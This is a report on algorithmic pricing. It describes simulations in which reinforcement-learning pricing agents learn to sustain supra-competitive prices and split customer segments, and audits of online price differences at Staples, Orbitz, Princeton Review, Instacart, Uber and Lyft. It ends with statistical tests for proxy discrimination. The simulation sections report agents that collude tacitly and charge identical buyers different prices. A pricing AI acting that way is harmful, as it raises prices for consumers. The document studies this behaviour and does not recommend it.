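The agents have better information about each buyer in the second row than in the first, which accounts for about a quarter of the total fall. The rest comes from having one agent handle many segments. Spillovers support whatever prices the other segments have, including low ones, so a few expensive segments can keep many cheap ones from changing. Consumers as a whole generally gained from finer segmentation.

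Better data did not ensure higher profits. When both agents treated all buyers alike, each earned 2.56 per round, and when both used 16 segments, each earned 1.68. When only one used 16 segments, it earned 2.10 and its less informed rival earned 2.24.

The better-informed agent gave up some of the most valuable buyers by quoting them more than the rival's single price, which gave the rival a reason to keep that price high. In the segments it won, the better-informed agent charged on average only a third of what buyers would have paid. It could have nearly doubled its profit by raising those prices, but the low prices left the rival little to gain from undercutting. Xu and colleagues describe this as one agent teaching the other to collude, but note that the agent has no such plan and is only repeating prices that have been profitable.

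Firms would also choose how much data to give their agents. If each firm picked the best number of segments given the other's choice, one would use four and the other none. Of all the combinations simulated, this one gave the firms the highest total profit and consumers the worst deal, and the firms would reach it without any contact.

### Labels that carry no information

In another set of simulations, every buyer would pay up to 12.5 and the labels contained no information about demand, so a single seller would have had no reason to charge the segments differently. Adding Xu and colleagues' figures for the segments that one agent won to those for the segments that the agents shared gives what buyers paid.

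| Number of segments | Paid at least half of 12.5 | Paid between a quarter and half | Paid less than a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 2 | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| 16 | 19% | 19% | 61% |

With 16 labels, about a fifth of segments paid 6.25 or more, while three fifths paid less than 3.13. These figures pool all 1,000 simulated markets, but prices also differed within markets, where high collusion in one segment tended to go with low collusion in the others. In markets with four segments, the two most expensive jumped to clearly higher prices in the final round of increases, on average, while the other two stayed low. Identical buyers in the same market therefore paid different prices because of a meaningless label.

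In the device example, competing agents can therefore charge two groups different average prices even when the groups have the same demand. Suppose everyone in H and L would pay up to $12.50, and two competing agents happen to settle on $8 for M owners and $3 for everyone else. Since 80% of H and 20% of L own M, H pays $7 on average and L pays $4. In another market the agents could just as easily settle on the opposite prices. Such gaps might roughly cancel out over many products, but for any one product they would last as long as the agents did not explore.

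This would not be proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because the device would be just as useful to each agent if all the customers belonged to H. It is useful only because the rival charges M owners a different price. Someone who checked the sales records within each group would find that the device predicts who buys at a given price, as in the device world. They could easily conclude that M owners value the product differently, when the competing agents' prices had created the difference in buying.

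The groups in this calculation were added to the simulation, where each buyer has only a willingness to pay and a label. The studies by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues also lack protected groups and real customer features, since a single demand formula represents all customers. The German study uses real prices, but it tracks stations' margins and not who bought the petrol.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require firms to add meaningless labels to their data, because more segments reduce collusion without revealing more about anyone. Their results indicate that average prices would fall, but similar customers would pay different prices for no explainable reason.

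### Would this happen in a real market?

One objection is that the agents learn too slowly. With moderate settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, and at that pace, this would take 97 years. For this reason, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) considers Q-learning impractical for learning in a live market.

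Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the agents settle, and that sellers can train an agent in a simulation before using it. However, when they paired agents that had trained with different partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a faster learner, soft actor-critic, in the same market. This deep reinforcement learning method uses neural networks in place of a table of estimates, so each result also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates one cell at a time. After 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 0.30, with individual runs between 0.10 and 0.60. A one-round price cut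 was unprofitable in 36% of tests. Another deep method reached gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, but by charging high prices whatever the rival did, which would make it easy to undercut.

So faster learning is possible, though with weaker results than Q-learning produced. Six years is still a long time for a market to stay the same, but a round doesn't have to last an hour. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, each round is one buyer, so a product with 10,000 buyers a day would reach five million rounds in 500 days.

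The high prices also depend on limited exploration. Bichler and colleagues cite research in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude. Frick discusses work in which agents also priced competitively when they used a model of demand to update their estimates for prices they had not charged. But sellers have a reason to limit exploration, since every trial price can lose a sale. Frick's own agents kept varying their prices throughout training and still earned profits above the competitive level.

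Some researchers doubt that Q-learning matters in practice. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports no evidence that it is widespread in pricing. The results for soft actor-critic and language models partly answer this objection by showing that supra-competitive prices don't require Q-learning, but they come from very simple markets. Frick's market has two identical firms, constant costs, predictable demand and no new competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most such experiments cover only two sellers, although theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more.

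The evidence that agents divide segments is even more limited. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and with agents that remembered the previous round. They expect deep reinforcement learning to behave similarly but did not test it.

### Whether to call it collusion

Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because agents could also charge them by mistake. For them, collusion requires a system of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable, and the price wars in their experiment seemed to provide one. Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, to include any supra-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without people having designed it.

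Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested whether the price wars were punishments. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, switched learning off, and found the same pattern. The rival nearly always cut its price after an undercut, and undercutting for one round did not increase an agent's profit in 92% of pairs. But in 94% of pairs, the rival also cut its price when the researchers forced an agent to raise its price. In 89% of pairs, prices ended up in the same place from any starting point, so they were bound to return to high levels after an undercut, and that return is weak evidence of a strategy.

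Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best plan for each agent against its partner, which could involve many price changes. On average, this plan would have raised the agent's profit by 17.5%. The agents never found these plans because they had stopped trying other prices. When the researchers trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the possible gain was still 10.4%.

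Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They pointed out that after a small undercut both prices fall further before they recover, which would be odd if prices were simply returning to their earlier level. Frick found that 83% of the price cuts that were unprofitable for one round were also unprofitable when an agent repeated them for five. Neither test rules out a more complicated plan that would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation is better evidence for Q-learning because it covers every possible plan. The question remains open for deep reinforcement learning.

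*Learning to Charge More* (2025) argues that Q-learning firms can lock in prices above the competitive level without any threat of retaliation, and notes that collusion legally requires an agreement. Because Xu and colleagues' agents keep no record of past prices, a test that looks for retaliation would not flag them, even in markets where identical buyers pay very different amounts.

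## What audits of online prices have found

Auditors of a real shop can only ask it for prices, or gather the prices that other people saw, and try to work out what caused the differences. They can't set each customer's willingness to pay or read the agent's estimates, as a researcher can in a simulation.

### Ways to collect prices

The most controlled method uses a scripted browser, a program that visits a website as a shopper would. The auditor runs several copies at the same time that differ in only one signal, such as whether the browser presents itself as an iPhone or a Windows computer. This can show that a particular signal changes the price, but only if the auditor thought to vary it. The copies also have no purchase history, so a shop that sets prices from years of purchases would treat each one as a new customer.

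Volunteers have real phones, accounts and purchase histories, so a crowd of them looking up the same product at the same time can uncover price differences that nobody predicted. Because the volunteers differ in many ways at once, including their location and the exact second they search, these audits rarely show why prices vary.

Researchers can also collect prices by place. Some shops ask for a postcode before they show a price, and some cities publish records of taxi or ride-hailing fares. Researchers can match these prices with census figures on who lives in each area. This covers far more people than any crowdsourced sample, but the census describes neighbourhoods, not individual customers.

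### Why an audit needs identical twins

Two shoppers can see different prices for reasons unrelated to either of them. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues list several in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). Shops change their prices and stock, a large site's data centres can hold inconsistent data, and many sites randomly show visitors different versions of a page to see which sells more.

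These audits estimate noise by running two identical copies of one of the scripted browsers. Suppose an auditor compares a shop's prices in Firefox and Safari and finds differences for 6% of products. If two identical Firefox browsers disagree on 5.5% of products, the choice of browser explains almost none of those differences, but if they disagree on only 0.5%, it explains nearly all of them. The comparison can show that there are more differences than noise would produce, but not whether any single difference was noise.

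Hannak and colleagues also sent all their searches at the same moment, to the same data centre, from neighbouring internet addresses in Boston. Even so, the two identical browsers never got matching results on the travel site Expedia. Each consistently matched a browser with quite different settings, so the researchers suspected that Expedia was using cookies, the small files a site stores on a visitor's computer, to sort visitors into random groups. They checked this with a browser that deleted its cookies after every search. Its results matched one group 62% of the time, a second 21% and a third 9%.

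At those rates, two identical browsers with separate cookies would land in the same group only about 44% of the time (0.62² + 0.21² + 0.09²). Someone comparing one Firefox browser with one Safari browser would therefore have seen different results more often than not, and could easily have blamed the browser. Repeating the test the next day wouldn't have helped, because a visitor who kept the same cookie usually stayed in the same group for weeks.

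### Staples and Orbitz

Many early audits did not use twins. In 2012, researchers from Telefónica and a Catalan university found that the prices of ebooks and office equipment varied with the visitor's location and the website they had come from. According to VentureBeat, this work inspired Wall Street Journal reporters to build their own test of online shops.

Wall Street Journal reporters simulated visits to the Staples website from more than 42,000 US ZIP codes. WORLD's *Only deal in town* gives the example of a stapler that cost $15.79 in one place and $14.29 in another, and puts the difference across several products at about 8%. The reporters compared the prices with local income, race, population and distance to the nearest Staples. Distance to a rival's store was by far the best explanation and appeared to account for more than 90% of the pattern, according to the Journal passage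 in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013).

Staples is one of the better-understood cases because the reporters controlled the signal that mattered and tested several explanations for its effect, although they acknowledged that the formula might have other inputs. IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data* reports that Staples and other companies in the investigation said their practices matched those of physical shops and reflected the cost of doing business in different places. That explanation does not fit the pattern the Journal found at Staples, where prices varied with distance to a competitor, which is not a cost.

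The Journal's other well-known story that year reported that the travel site Orbitz had begun experimenting with showing Mac users different and sometimes more expensive hotels. People often misremember it as a case of higher prices for Mac users. Orbitz had found that Mac users spent up to 30% more a night on hotels, according to Fox News' *Mac users steered to pricier hotels on Orbitz* (2015), a reprint of the story. In searches for some places, such as Miami Beach, the hotels on a Mac user's first page cost about 11% more than those on a PC user's. In several major cities, Mac and PC users saw the same results, according to Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012).

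Orbitz steered Mac users toward pricier hotels by changing which hotels they saw first, while a given hotel cost the same on a Mac as on a PC. *Mac Users May See Pricier Options on Orbitz* (Brown, 2012) reports that the chief executive, Barney Harford, called the idea of charging more by computer model "nonsense". Steering can still affect what people spend, since 90% of customers booked from the first page of results and a quarter booked the hotel at the top. An auditor who compared prices hotel by hotel would have missed this. Orbitz dropped the practice after a month, according to Hannak and colleagues.

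### Browsers, cookies and countries

The Telefónica team later gave 340 people in 18 countries a browser extension for comparing prices (Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2013, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*). When a user highlighted a price, computers in 14 places around the world requested the same page. Users checked 1,500 prices on 600 sites between January and May 2013, and the researchers used the results to identify the retailers where prices differed most. They then collected 188,000 prices from 21 of these retailers by checking up to 100 products at each, every day for a week.

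At most of these retailers, prices differed between places by 10% to 30%. Some cheap products cost three times as much in one place as in another, while the gap for products worth several thousand dollars was always below 50%. Finland was usually the most expensive country. Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain, tended to charge more in New York than in Chicago. Mikians and colleagues discarded any gap that the day's highest and lowest exchange rates could explain, and checked by hand that tax and shipping were not responsible.

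The researchers also tested whether prices depended on the shopper. They trained one browser to look like an affluent shopper and another to look like someone on a budget, kept the time and location fixed, and found no price differences. Amazon ebook prices did vary between three logged-in users and a visitor without an account, but in no consistent direction. The audit therefore gives good evidence that shops priced by location, but no evidence that they priced by apparent wealth. The researchers selected the 21 retailers from shops with visible price differences, so the results give little indication of how common the practice was.

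Hannak and colleagues audited 16 large American sites in spring 2014, using both recruited users and scripted browsers. Theirs was the first audit to include twins throughout. They paid 300 people $1 each to run searches through a server, which sent two identical searches from blank browsers at the same time. If a user's results differed from a blank browser's more often than the two blank browsers' results differed from each other, something about the user caused the difference. The researchers found such differences on four general retailers and five travel sites.

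On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. Where real users' prices did differ, they were higher on average, sometimes by hundreds of dollars. One user saw a hotel at $633 while both blank browsers saw it at $565. Some people got unusual results on several sites, which suggests they had something in common, but the researchers couldn't identify it, and neither browser nor operating system explained it.

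The scripted browsers gave more specific answers, since each test varied only one feature.

| Site | What made the difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | About 5% of hotels cheaper, by $12 on average |
| Travelocity | Using Apple's iOS | About 5% of hotels cheaper, by about $15 |
| Home Depot | Using an Android phone | About 6% of products dearer, by about $0.41 |
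| Home Depot | Using any mobile browser | More expensive products in the results |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | Random group | More expensive hotels first for some groups, same prices |
| Priceline | Past clicks and bookings | Different order, same prices |

These effects are small, and most of the price changes were discounts. The device effects also differed in direction. Travelocity offered iPhone users lower prices, possibly to attract mobile customers, whereas Orbitz had earlier steered Mac users towards more expensive hotels.

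Hannak and colleagues also tested whether past spending affected prices. For a week, some of their accounts booked expensive hotel rooms, averaging $329 a night, and others booked cheap ones, averaging $108. None of the sites charged the two kinds of account different prices afterwards. But a site that ignores a week of bookings might still use several years of them.

Orbitz confirmed the discounts for members but objected to the researchers calling price discrimination "anti-consumer", and the researchers removed the term. Expedia confirmed that it ran extensive random tests. It denied price discrimination on rental cars and couldn't explain the differences the paid users had seen there.

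The researchers stress that such a method can find personalisation but can't show that it is absent, because a site may respond to something they didn't vary. Audits of web pages would also miss personalised discounts sent by email, such as those from the home-decor retailer that Baek and colleagues studied, which shows everyone the same prices online. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, describes this arrangement as one way for a shop to make price differences hard to detect. He concludes that most shops did not appear to adapt prices to individual consumers at the time, and that there was no hard evidence of airlines doing so. An audit of 25 airline websites, which he and Hannak and colleagues both cite, found no such pricing.

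### Postcode prices and Asian customers

None of these audits recorded anyone's race. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, did so indirectly in 2015 when it examined the Princeton Review, which prepares students for American college entrance exams. The company's website asked for a ZIP code before quoting a price for online tutoring.

A group of Harvard students first noticed that The Princeton Review's prices for online SAT tutoring varied by ZIP code. In *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, Vafa, Haigh and colleagues (2015) entered 32,989 ZIP codes and found three prices for the same package. It cost $2,760 in 74% of ZIP codes, $3,000 in 18% and $3,240 in the rest. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin repeated the test for ProPublica with the most expensive package, which cost between $6,600 and $8,400, and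 matched the prices with census data.

Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live where the company charged one of the higher prices. People in high-income ZIP codes were about twice as likely as people elsewhere to see a higher price, so income alone might have explained the gap. To check, Larson and colleagues split the ZIP codes at the national median income and compared people within each group. Asian residents were 2.2 times as likely to face a higher price in the poorer group and 1.4 times as likely in the richer group. The results held when they left out New York City, where everyone paid the top price.

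ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* reports that a ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, whose population was 70.5% Asian, got the highest price, although its median household income was only $41,884. Princeton Review charged one price across the whole New York area, so Flushing paid the same as Manhattan.

Census data are unusually useful here because the price depended only on the ZIP code. Everyone in Flushing saw the same price, so the share of Asian residents in each price zone accurately measures who faced which price, though not who bought tutoring. If Asian families were more likely to want it, their share of the customers paying the high price would be larger than their share of the residents.

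The Princeton Review said that its prices reflected its costs and the competition in each area. It said tutors typically lived in the same areas as their students, though ProPublica found the service on sale as "24-hr Online Tutoring". It added that the expensive areas also had more journalists, financial workers and Democratic voters. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether the price gap was discriminatory. If local tutors cost more in New York, the part of the gap that covers their higher pay isn't price discrimination. Any part charged because New Yorkers were willing to pay more is price discrimination by location, with a disparate impact on Asian customers.

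It was also proxy discrimination under the narrower definitions only if ZIP code was useful to the company partly because it indicated who was Asian. That depends on demand within each zone, which nobody outside the company could check without sales records. Zuiderveen Borgesius raises the plausible possibility that the company tried different prices in different areas and kept the high ones wherever people went on buying. An agent rewarded for revenue would do the same, but ProPublica describes a regional price list with four prices, not a learning agent.

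In November 2019, Sweeney's *Investigation Plan* proposed repeating the audit and reported that the website no longer worked the same way. It now seemed to infer the visitor's location from the internet address. In spot checks, two browsers on the same computer in Massachusetts got different prices for the same service. Because neither browser was paired with an identical one for comparison, the difference could have come from a random price test, pricing based on the browser, or a price change between the two visits.

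### Fares by neighbourhood in Chicago

Pandey and Caliskan studied Uber and Lyft fares in Chicago in *Disparate impact of artificial intelligence bias in ridehailing economy's price discrimination algorithms*. They found higher fares for trips connected with lower-income and non-white neighbourhoods, according to Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026). Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics instead of data on drivers.

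Lyft has a point about the limits of the data. The Princeton Review charged everyone in a ZIP code the same price, but ride-hailing fares are set for each trip. A more expensive trip from a mostly Black neighbourhood could have a white passenger, and census data would not show this. Data on drivers would also matter, because a shortage of drivers in those neighbourhoods would raise fares through ordinary dynamic pricing.

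The gap remains despite this objection. If residents of non-white neighbourhoods regularly pay more to travel from home, they bear a burden whatever the cause, and disparate impact is about that burden. The gap is much weaker evidence that the software uses location as a proxy for race. Consumer Reports also mentions research which found that Uber charged more for trips to and from expensive hotels. If location stood in for wealth in both cases, the poorer neighbourhoods should pay less. A mixture of influences, including where drivers are, seems more likely.

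### Instacart's grocery prices

In December 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the media non-profit More Perfect Union published *Same Cart, Different Price*, an audit of prices on Instacart, which calls itself the largest online grocery marketplace in North America. The researchers asked 437 people to fill online baskets with the same 18 to 20 items at the same time, from one of five Safeway or Target stores in four cities. Most took part by video call in September 2025, choosing store pick-up so that delivery costs would not affect the prices. After incomplete and incorrect submissions were removed, 193 people remained.

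About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and for some the gap was 23%. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets varied by about 7%. One group shopping together in a Washington conference room saw the same pattern as the people on video calls, so differences in location can't have been the cause.

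The researchers estimated that these price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That figure is best read as an upper limit. It is 7% of a yearly grocery bill of $17,424, and 7% is close to the gap between the most and least expensive baskets at a single store. One family would pay that much more than another only if it were always in the highest-priced group and the other were always in the lowest. The audit looked at each shopper only once, so it can't show whether the same shoppers keep getting higher or lower prices.

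At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and all members of a group saw the same prices on every item. This resembles the random groups on Expedia. Instacart said that it does assign customers to test groups at random, by product category and location, and that the tests use no personal or demographic data. It described the tests as short and limited, with only 10 retailers taking part. ABC News' *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) reports that the company said the tests help retailers learn what matters most to consumers.

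The researchers asked participants about their age, race, gender and income, and found no meaningful link between any of these and the prices they saw. That fits Instacart's account. The audit is more informative than most because the auditors collected group membership and published a result that did not help their case. But the sample was small, so the audit makes a large demographic gap unlikely without ruling out a small one. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, basket totals typically differed from the average by about 2.5%. With that much variation, 193 shoppers split into two equal groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1% in the average bill. If one group had only 20 of the 193 shoppers, the gap would have to be about 1.7% for the same chance of detection.

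Instacart's denial covers only the price tests. The company acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotions. Its documents describe offers that depend on whether someone is a new customer or lives near a competing shop, and it has said that its experiments can take age, sex and household income into account. The audit found no sign that the software was using these capabilities.

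Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices on Instacart's app. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs, and that it had been testing how large that charge should be. It said the tests on Target's prices had ended. The other retailers either declined to comment or didn't answer questions about the tests. In a smaller check in November 2025, 88 volunteers found similar price variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

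Learning agents also collect their data through random tests, the exploration described earlier. Instacart bought Eversight, the software behind its tests, in 2022. In 2024 its chief executive said that the company's pricing algorithms helped identify the product categories where customers were more price-sensitive and set prices accordingly. Random prices don't discriminate against anyone on average, but the records show who still buys at $4.79, and a seller who joins them to customer data can set different prices for different segments. An audit done during the test will find random prices, but one done a few months later may find prices that vary by segment.

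### Uber and Lyft

Consumer Reports tested ride-hailing prices in March and April 2026 and published the results that June. It recruited 174 volunteers to look up the same trips at nearly the same time. They checked 30 routes in 17 states remotely, half on Uber and half on Lyft, and bought rides in person in Portland, Oregon. Across the 30 routes, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was about 50%. On a Lyft route across Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices. About half of them would have paid roughly $40, while seven saw less than $31 and at least one saw around $65.

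Both companies denied personalising base fares. Consumer Reports does not dispute this, but questions whether market conditions alone can explain such large gaps. Uber says in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that it doesn't set prices from phone models, battery levels, other device information, protected characteristics or riders' individual behaviour. It argues that the volunteers were pricing different trips, because demand, traffic and the supply of drivers can change within seconds. Two phones side by side may also report slightly different pick-up points.

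Uber makes a good point about timing. The volunteers' screenshots recorded the minute but not the second, and they show when someone saved the price, not when the app requested it. Uber also keeps a fare fixed for a while as the rider decides. Two people with screenshots from 5:47 p.m. could therefore have requested their fares at different times.

Uber and Lyft also say that the audit may have changed the prices it measured. If dozens of people request the same trip at once, the software may register a jump in demand and raise the fare for those who ask last. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University and one of Hannak's co-authors, doubted that a few dozen people could do this in large cities outside rush hour. Consumer Reports could have tested this by having five people check fares for a route one evening and fifty the next. If the checking raised fares, the larger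 group should have seen more high prices.

The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. The difference between the highest and lowest price grows with the number of people who look, even when prices don't depend on who is looking. If every fare varied randomly around a common average, typically by 5%, two riders would see fares about 6% apart on average. Among ten riders, the highest and lowest would be about 15% apart, and among fifty about 22%. Uber points out that more than 80% of the original fares in the data it received were within 5% of the median. That is compatible with a 50% gap between the highest and lowest fares.

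Uber and Consumer Reports also differ partly because Uber's figure concerns fares before discounts, while Consumer Reports looked at what people would have paid. On one Uber route near Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded their fares at 5:47 p.m. Base fares ranged from roughly $55 to $60, a gap of about 9%. After discounts for 13 of the riders, fares ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38%. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 riders saw base fares of either about $12.93 or $14.99 in the same minute, but final prices as low as $2.28.

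So most of the spread on these two routes came from discounts, which both companies say they personalise. Uber told CBS News that it "does not personalize prices, period", but this seems to be true only if a discount is not part of the price. Neither company gave Consumer Reports a full list of what determines who gets a discount. Uber said that race, gender, ethnicity and disability play no part in base fares or promotions. Lyft says in its privacy policy that it may infer a rider's gender from a first name, but doesn't say that this affects offers.

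Consumer Reports classed nearly 11% of the advertised discounts as fake. One rider in Florida saw a fare of $65.95 next to a crossed-out $82.08, while another saw $65.95 with no discount, as did roughly 40 others, within a few cents. Uber replied that the crossed-out fare may have been correct when that rider saw it, and that the banner "Fares lower than usual" compares the fare with past ones and doesn't advertise a discount. Similarly, the Instacart audit found that ketchup cost everyone $4.99 while the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. An auditor who compared discounts instead of final prices would have concluded that some of these customers were getting a better deal.

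### From a price gap to proxy discrimination

The shop from the earlier example charges owners of device M $10 and everyone else $6. Half of its customers own M, so if 100 volunteers look up the price, about 50 see $10 and 50 see $6. A shop that set the price for each new account by coin toss would produce the same result, and so might a shop that raised its price from $6 to $10 while the volunteers were looking. A few more checks would distinguish these shops.

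| Check | Random test | Price changing by the second | Pricing by device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical new accounts, same second | Often differ | Agree | Agree |
| One account used on two devices, same second | Agree, if the account keeps its group | Agree | Differ |
| Average price for groups H and L | Equal | Equal, if both shop at the same times | Higher for H |

The first two rows show whether the shop personalises its prices. Neither the Instacart audit nor the Uber and Lyft audit included identical accounts. In the Atlanta case, exact request times alone would have helped a lot. If everyone quoted $12.93 asked before everyone quoted $14.99, the price probably rose within the minute. If the two fares alternated, timing can't explain the difference.

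Only the last row concerns the groups, and to test it the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. If 80% of H and 20% of L own M, a few dozen volunteers would be enough to see the difference. Real signals are usually weaker. If 55% of H and 45% of L owned M, an auditor would need about 390 people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, more than took part in either the 2025 or the 2026 audit. The auditor would also have to control for legitimate reasons for the gap, much as researchers who audit insurance premiums use regression to control for risk factors.

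Even a clear gap between H and L would not show proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition or the actuarial one, because the shop would quote the same prices in the group world and the device world. Most auditors stop before checkout, so they learn the shop's prices but nothing about demand. Telling the two worlds apart would take the experiment described earlier, in which a seller varies prices at random and asks buyers about their group.

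Consumer Reports and Uber held different parts of the evidence in their dispute over ride fares. Consumer Reports had the screenshots and knew which fare each volunteer had seen, while Uber knew when each request had arrived and how many drivers were nearby. Consumer Reports gave Uber partial data that left out the volunteers' locations and request times, so Uber couldn't find the trips in its records. Uber keeps the factors behind its fares secret as "sensitive intellectual property".

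## Statistical tests for proxy use

An auditor who can query thousands of prices or obtain a seller's records usually uses regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another while other recorded variables stay fixed. A regression on prices can measure the gap between H and L and show whether the device accounts for it. A regression on purchases can help distinguish the group world from the device world.

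### Regressing prices, then purchases

Conditional demographic parity means equal average prices across groups once accepted cost or risk factors are held fixed. An auditor can test it with the regression

price = μ + β × A + γ × X + r

A is 1 for members of H and 0 for members of L, X stands for the accepted factors, and r is the part of the price that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the remaining gap between the groups, so parity holds when it is zero. In the device example nothing affects costs, so X is empty and β is $9.20 − $6.80 = $2.40. This result depends on which factors the auditor accepts. If the auditor accepted the device as legitimate and added it to X, β would be zero, because customers with the same device pay the same price.

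The coefficient-shift test examines a suspected proxy, W. It builds on the framework that Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed for removing proxy effects from models that assign prices or eligibility. The auditor runs the same regression twice and adds the group the second time:

y = μ + φ × W + γ × X + r

y = μ′ + φ′ × W + κ × A + γ′ × X + r′

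If the coefficient on W changes when the group enters, W was carrying part of the group's effect. The size of the change is

φ − φ′ = κ × d

where d is how much more common group H is among people with W than among people without it, after allowing for X. In the example 80% of M owners and 20% of everyone else belong to H, so d is 0.6.

The auditor can use either prices or purchases as y. Suppose the shop quotes $10 to everyone for a while and records who buys.

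| What the auditor regresses | World | Coefficient on device | After adding group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Both | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Purchases at $10 | Group world | 0.36 | 0 |
| Purchases at $10 | Device world | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Purchases at $10 | Halfway world | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The device explains the whole price difference, so the group adds nothing to the price regression. The same is true of any blinded agent if the regression includes all the agent's inputs and combines them as the agent does. In the purchase regression for the group world, κ is 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.6 removes the whole 0.36. An auditor therefore needs demand data to tell the two worlds apart. Pope and Sydnor's illustration used employment profiling, where the model predicts what happens to people. The FTC applied the same logic to insurance in 2007, when it checked whether credit-based scores predicted claims costs by acting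 as proxies for race or neighbourhood income.

A price regression can flag the wrong variable. Suppose the auditor doesn't know that the agent uses the device and tests the customer's region instead. If 70% of H and 30% of L live in the north, and within each group northerners are no more likely than others to own M, average prices are $0.96 higher in the north. When the auditor adds the group to the regression, the coefficient on region falls from 0.96 to zero and the group's coefficient is 2.40. By this test, region looks like a perfect stand-in for the group, although the agent never uses it. The same test does not flag the device, which the agent does use.

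### The same price every time

The standard error of an estimate measures how far the estimate would typically move if the auditor drew a different sample. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, show that audits of pricing software usually calculate it wrongly. The standard formula treats r as random noise of the same size for everyone. But most pricing software always returns the same price for the same inputs, so r is a fixed part of the pricing rule that the regression misses, such as a surcharge for certain areas. It may be much larger for one group than for another.

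For a simple comparison of two groups, the standard formula pools the spread of prices across everyone, while the corrected one keeps each group's spread separate:

standard: s² × (1/n_H + 1/n_L)

corrected: s_H²/n_H + s_L²/n_L

Both give the square of the standard error, and n is the number of customers. Suppose half of H and nobody in L owns M, so that H pays $8 on average and everyone in L pays $6. With 100 customers from H and 900 from L, the standard formula gives a standard error of about 7 cents for the $2 gap, but the true figure is 20 cents. With 900 from H and 100 from L, the standard formula gives 20 cents and the true figure is about 7. Because the error can go in either direction, the auditor can't simply add a safety margin.

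With more variables, the corrected formula is

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ r̂ᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹

where X is now the table of all the regression's variables, xᵢ is customer i's row and r̂ᵢ is the part of that customer's price that the regression missed. Statisticians have used this "sandwich" formula since 1980 for noise of unequal size. Huang and Hooker recommend a version called HC3, which gives extra weight to the misses for unusual customers.

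The coefficient-shift test needs a further correction. The variance of the shift is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 × Cov(φ, φ′)

According to Huang and Hooker, the standard practice is to treat the two regressions as independent and drop the last term. But both use the same prices, so a sample that makes φ too high also tends to make φ′ too high, and the errors mostly cancel in the difference. Dropping the last term therefore makes the shift look far less certain than it is.

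### Pass, fail or not enough data

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no gap. With a small sample, the test often fails to reject this assumption even when the gap is large, and with a huge sample, it rejects the assumption over a gap of a few cents. Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, which drug regulators adopted to check that two medicines have the same effect. The assumption here is that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance, and a seller passes only if the data rule this out.

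The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The seller passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information" and the auditor should collect more data. The table uses a tolerance of 5% of the average price, or 40 cents in the device example.

| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
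|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.05 | $0.17 to $0.33 | Gap found | Pass |
| $0.25 | $0.20 | −$0.08 to $0.58 | No gap found | Insufficient information |
| $2.40 | $0.10 | $2.24 to $2.56 | Gap found | Fail |

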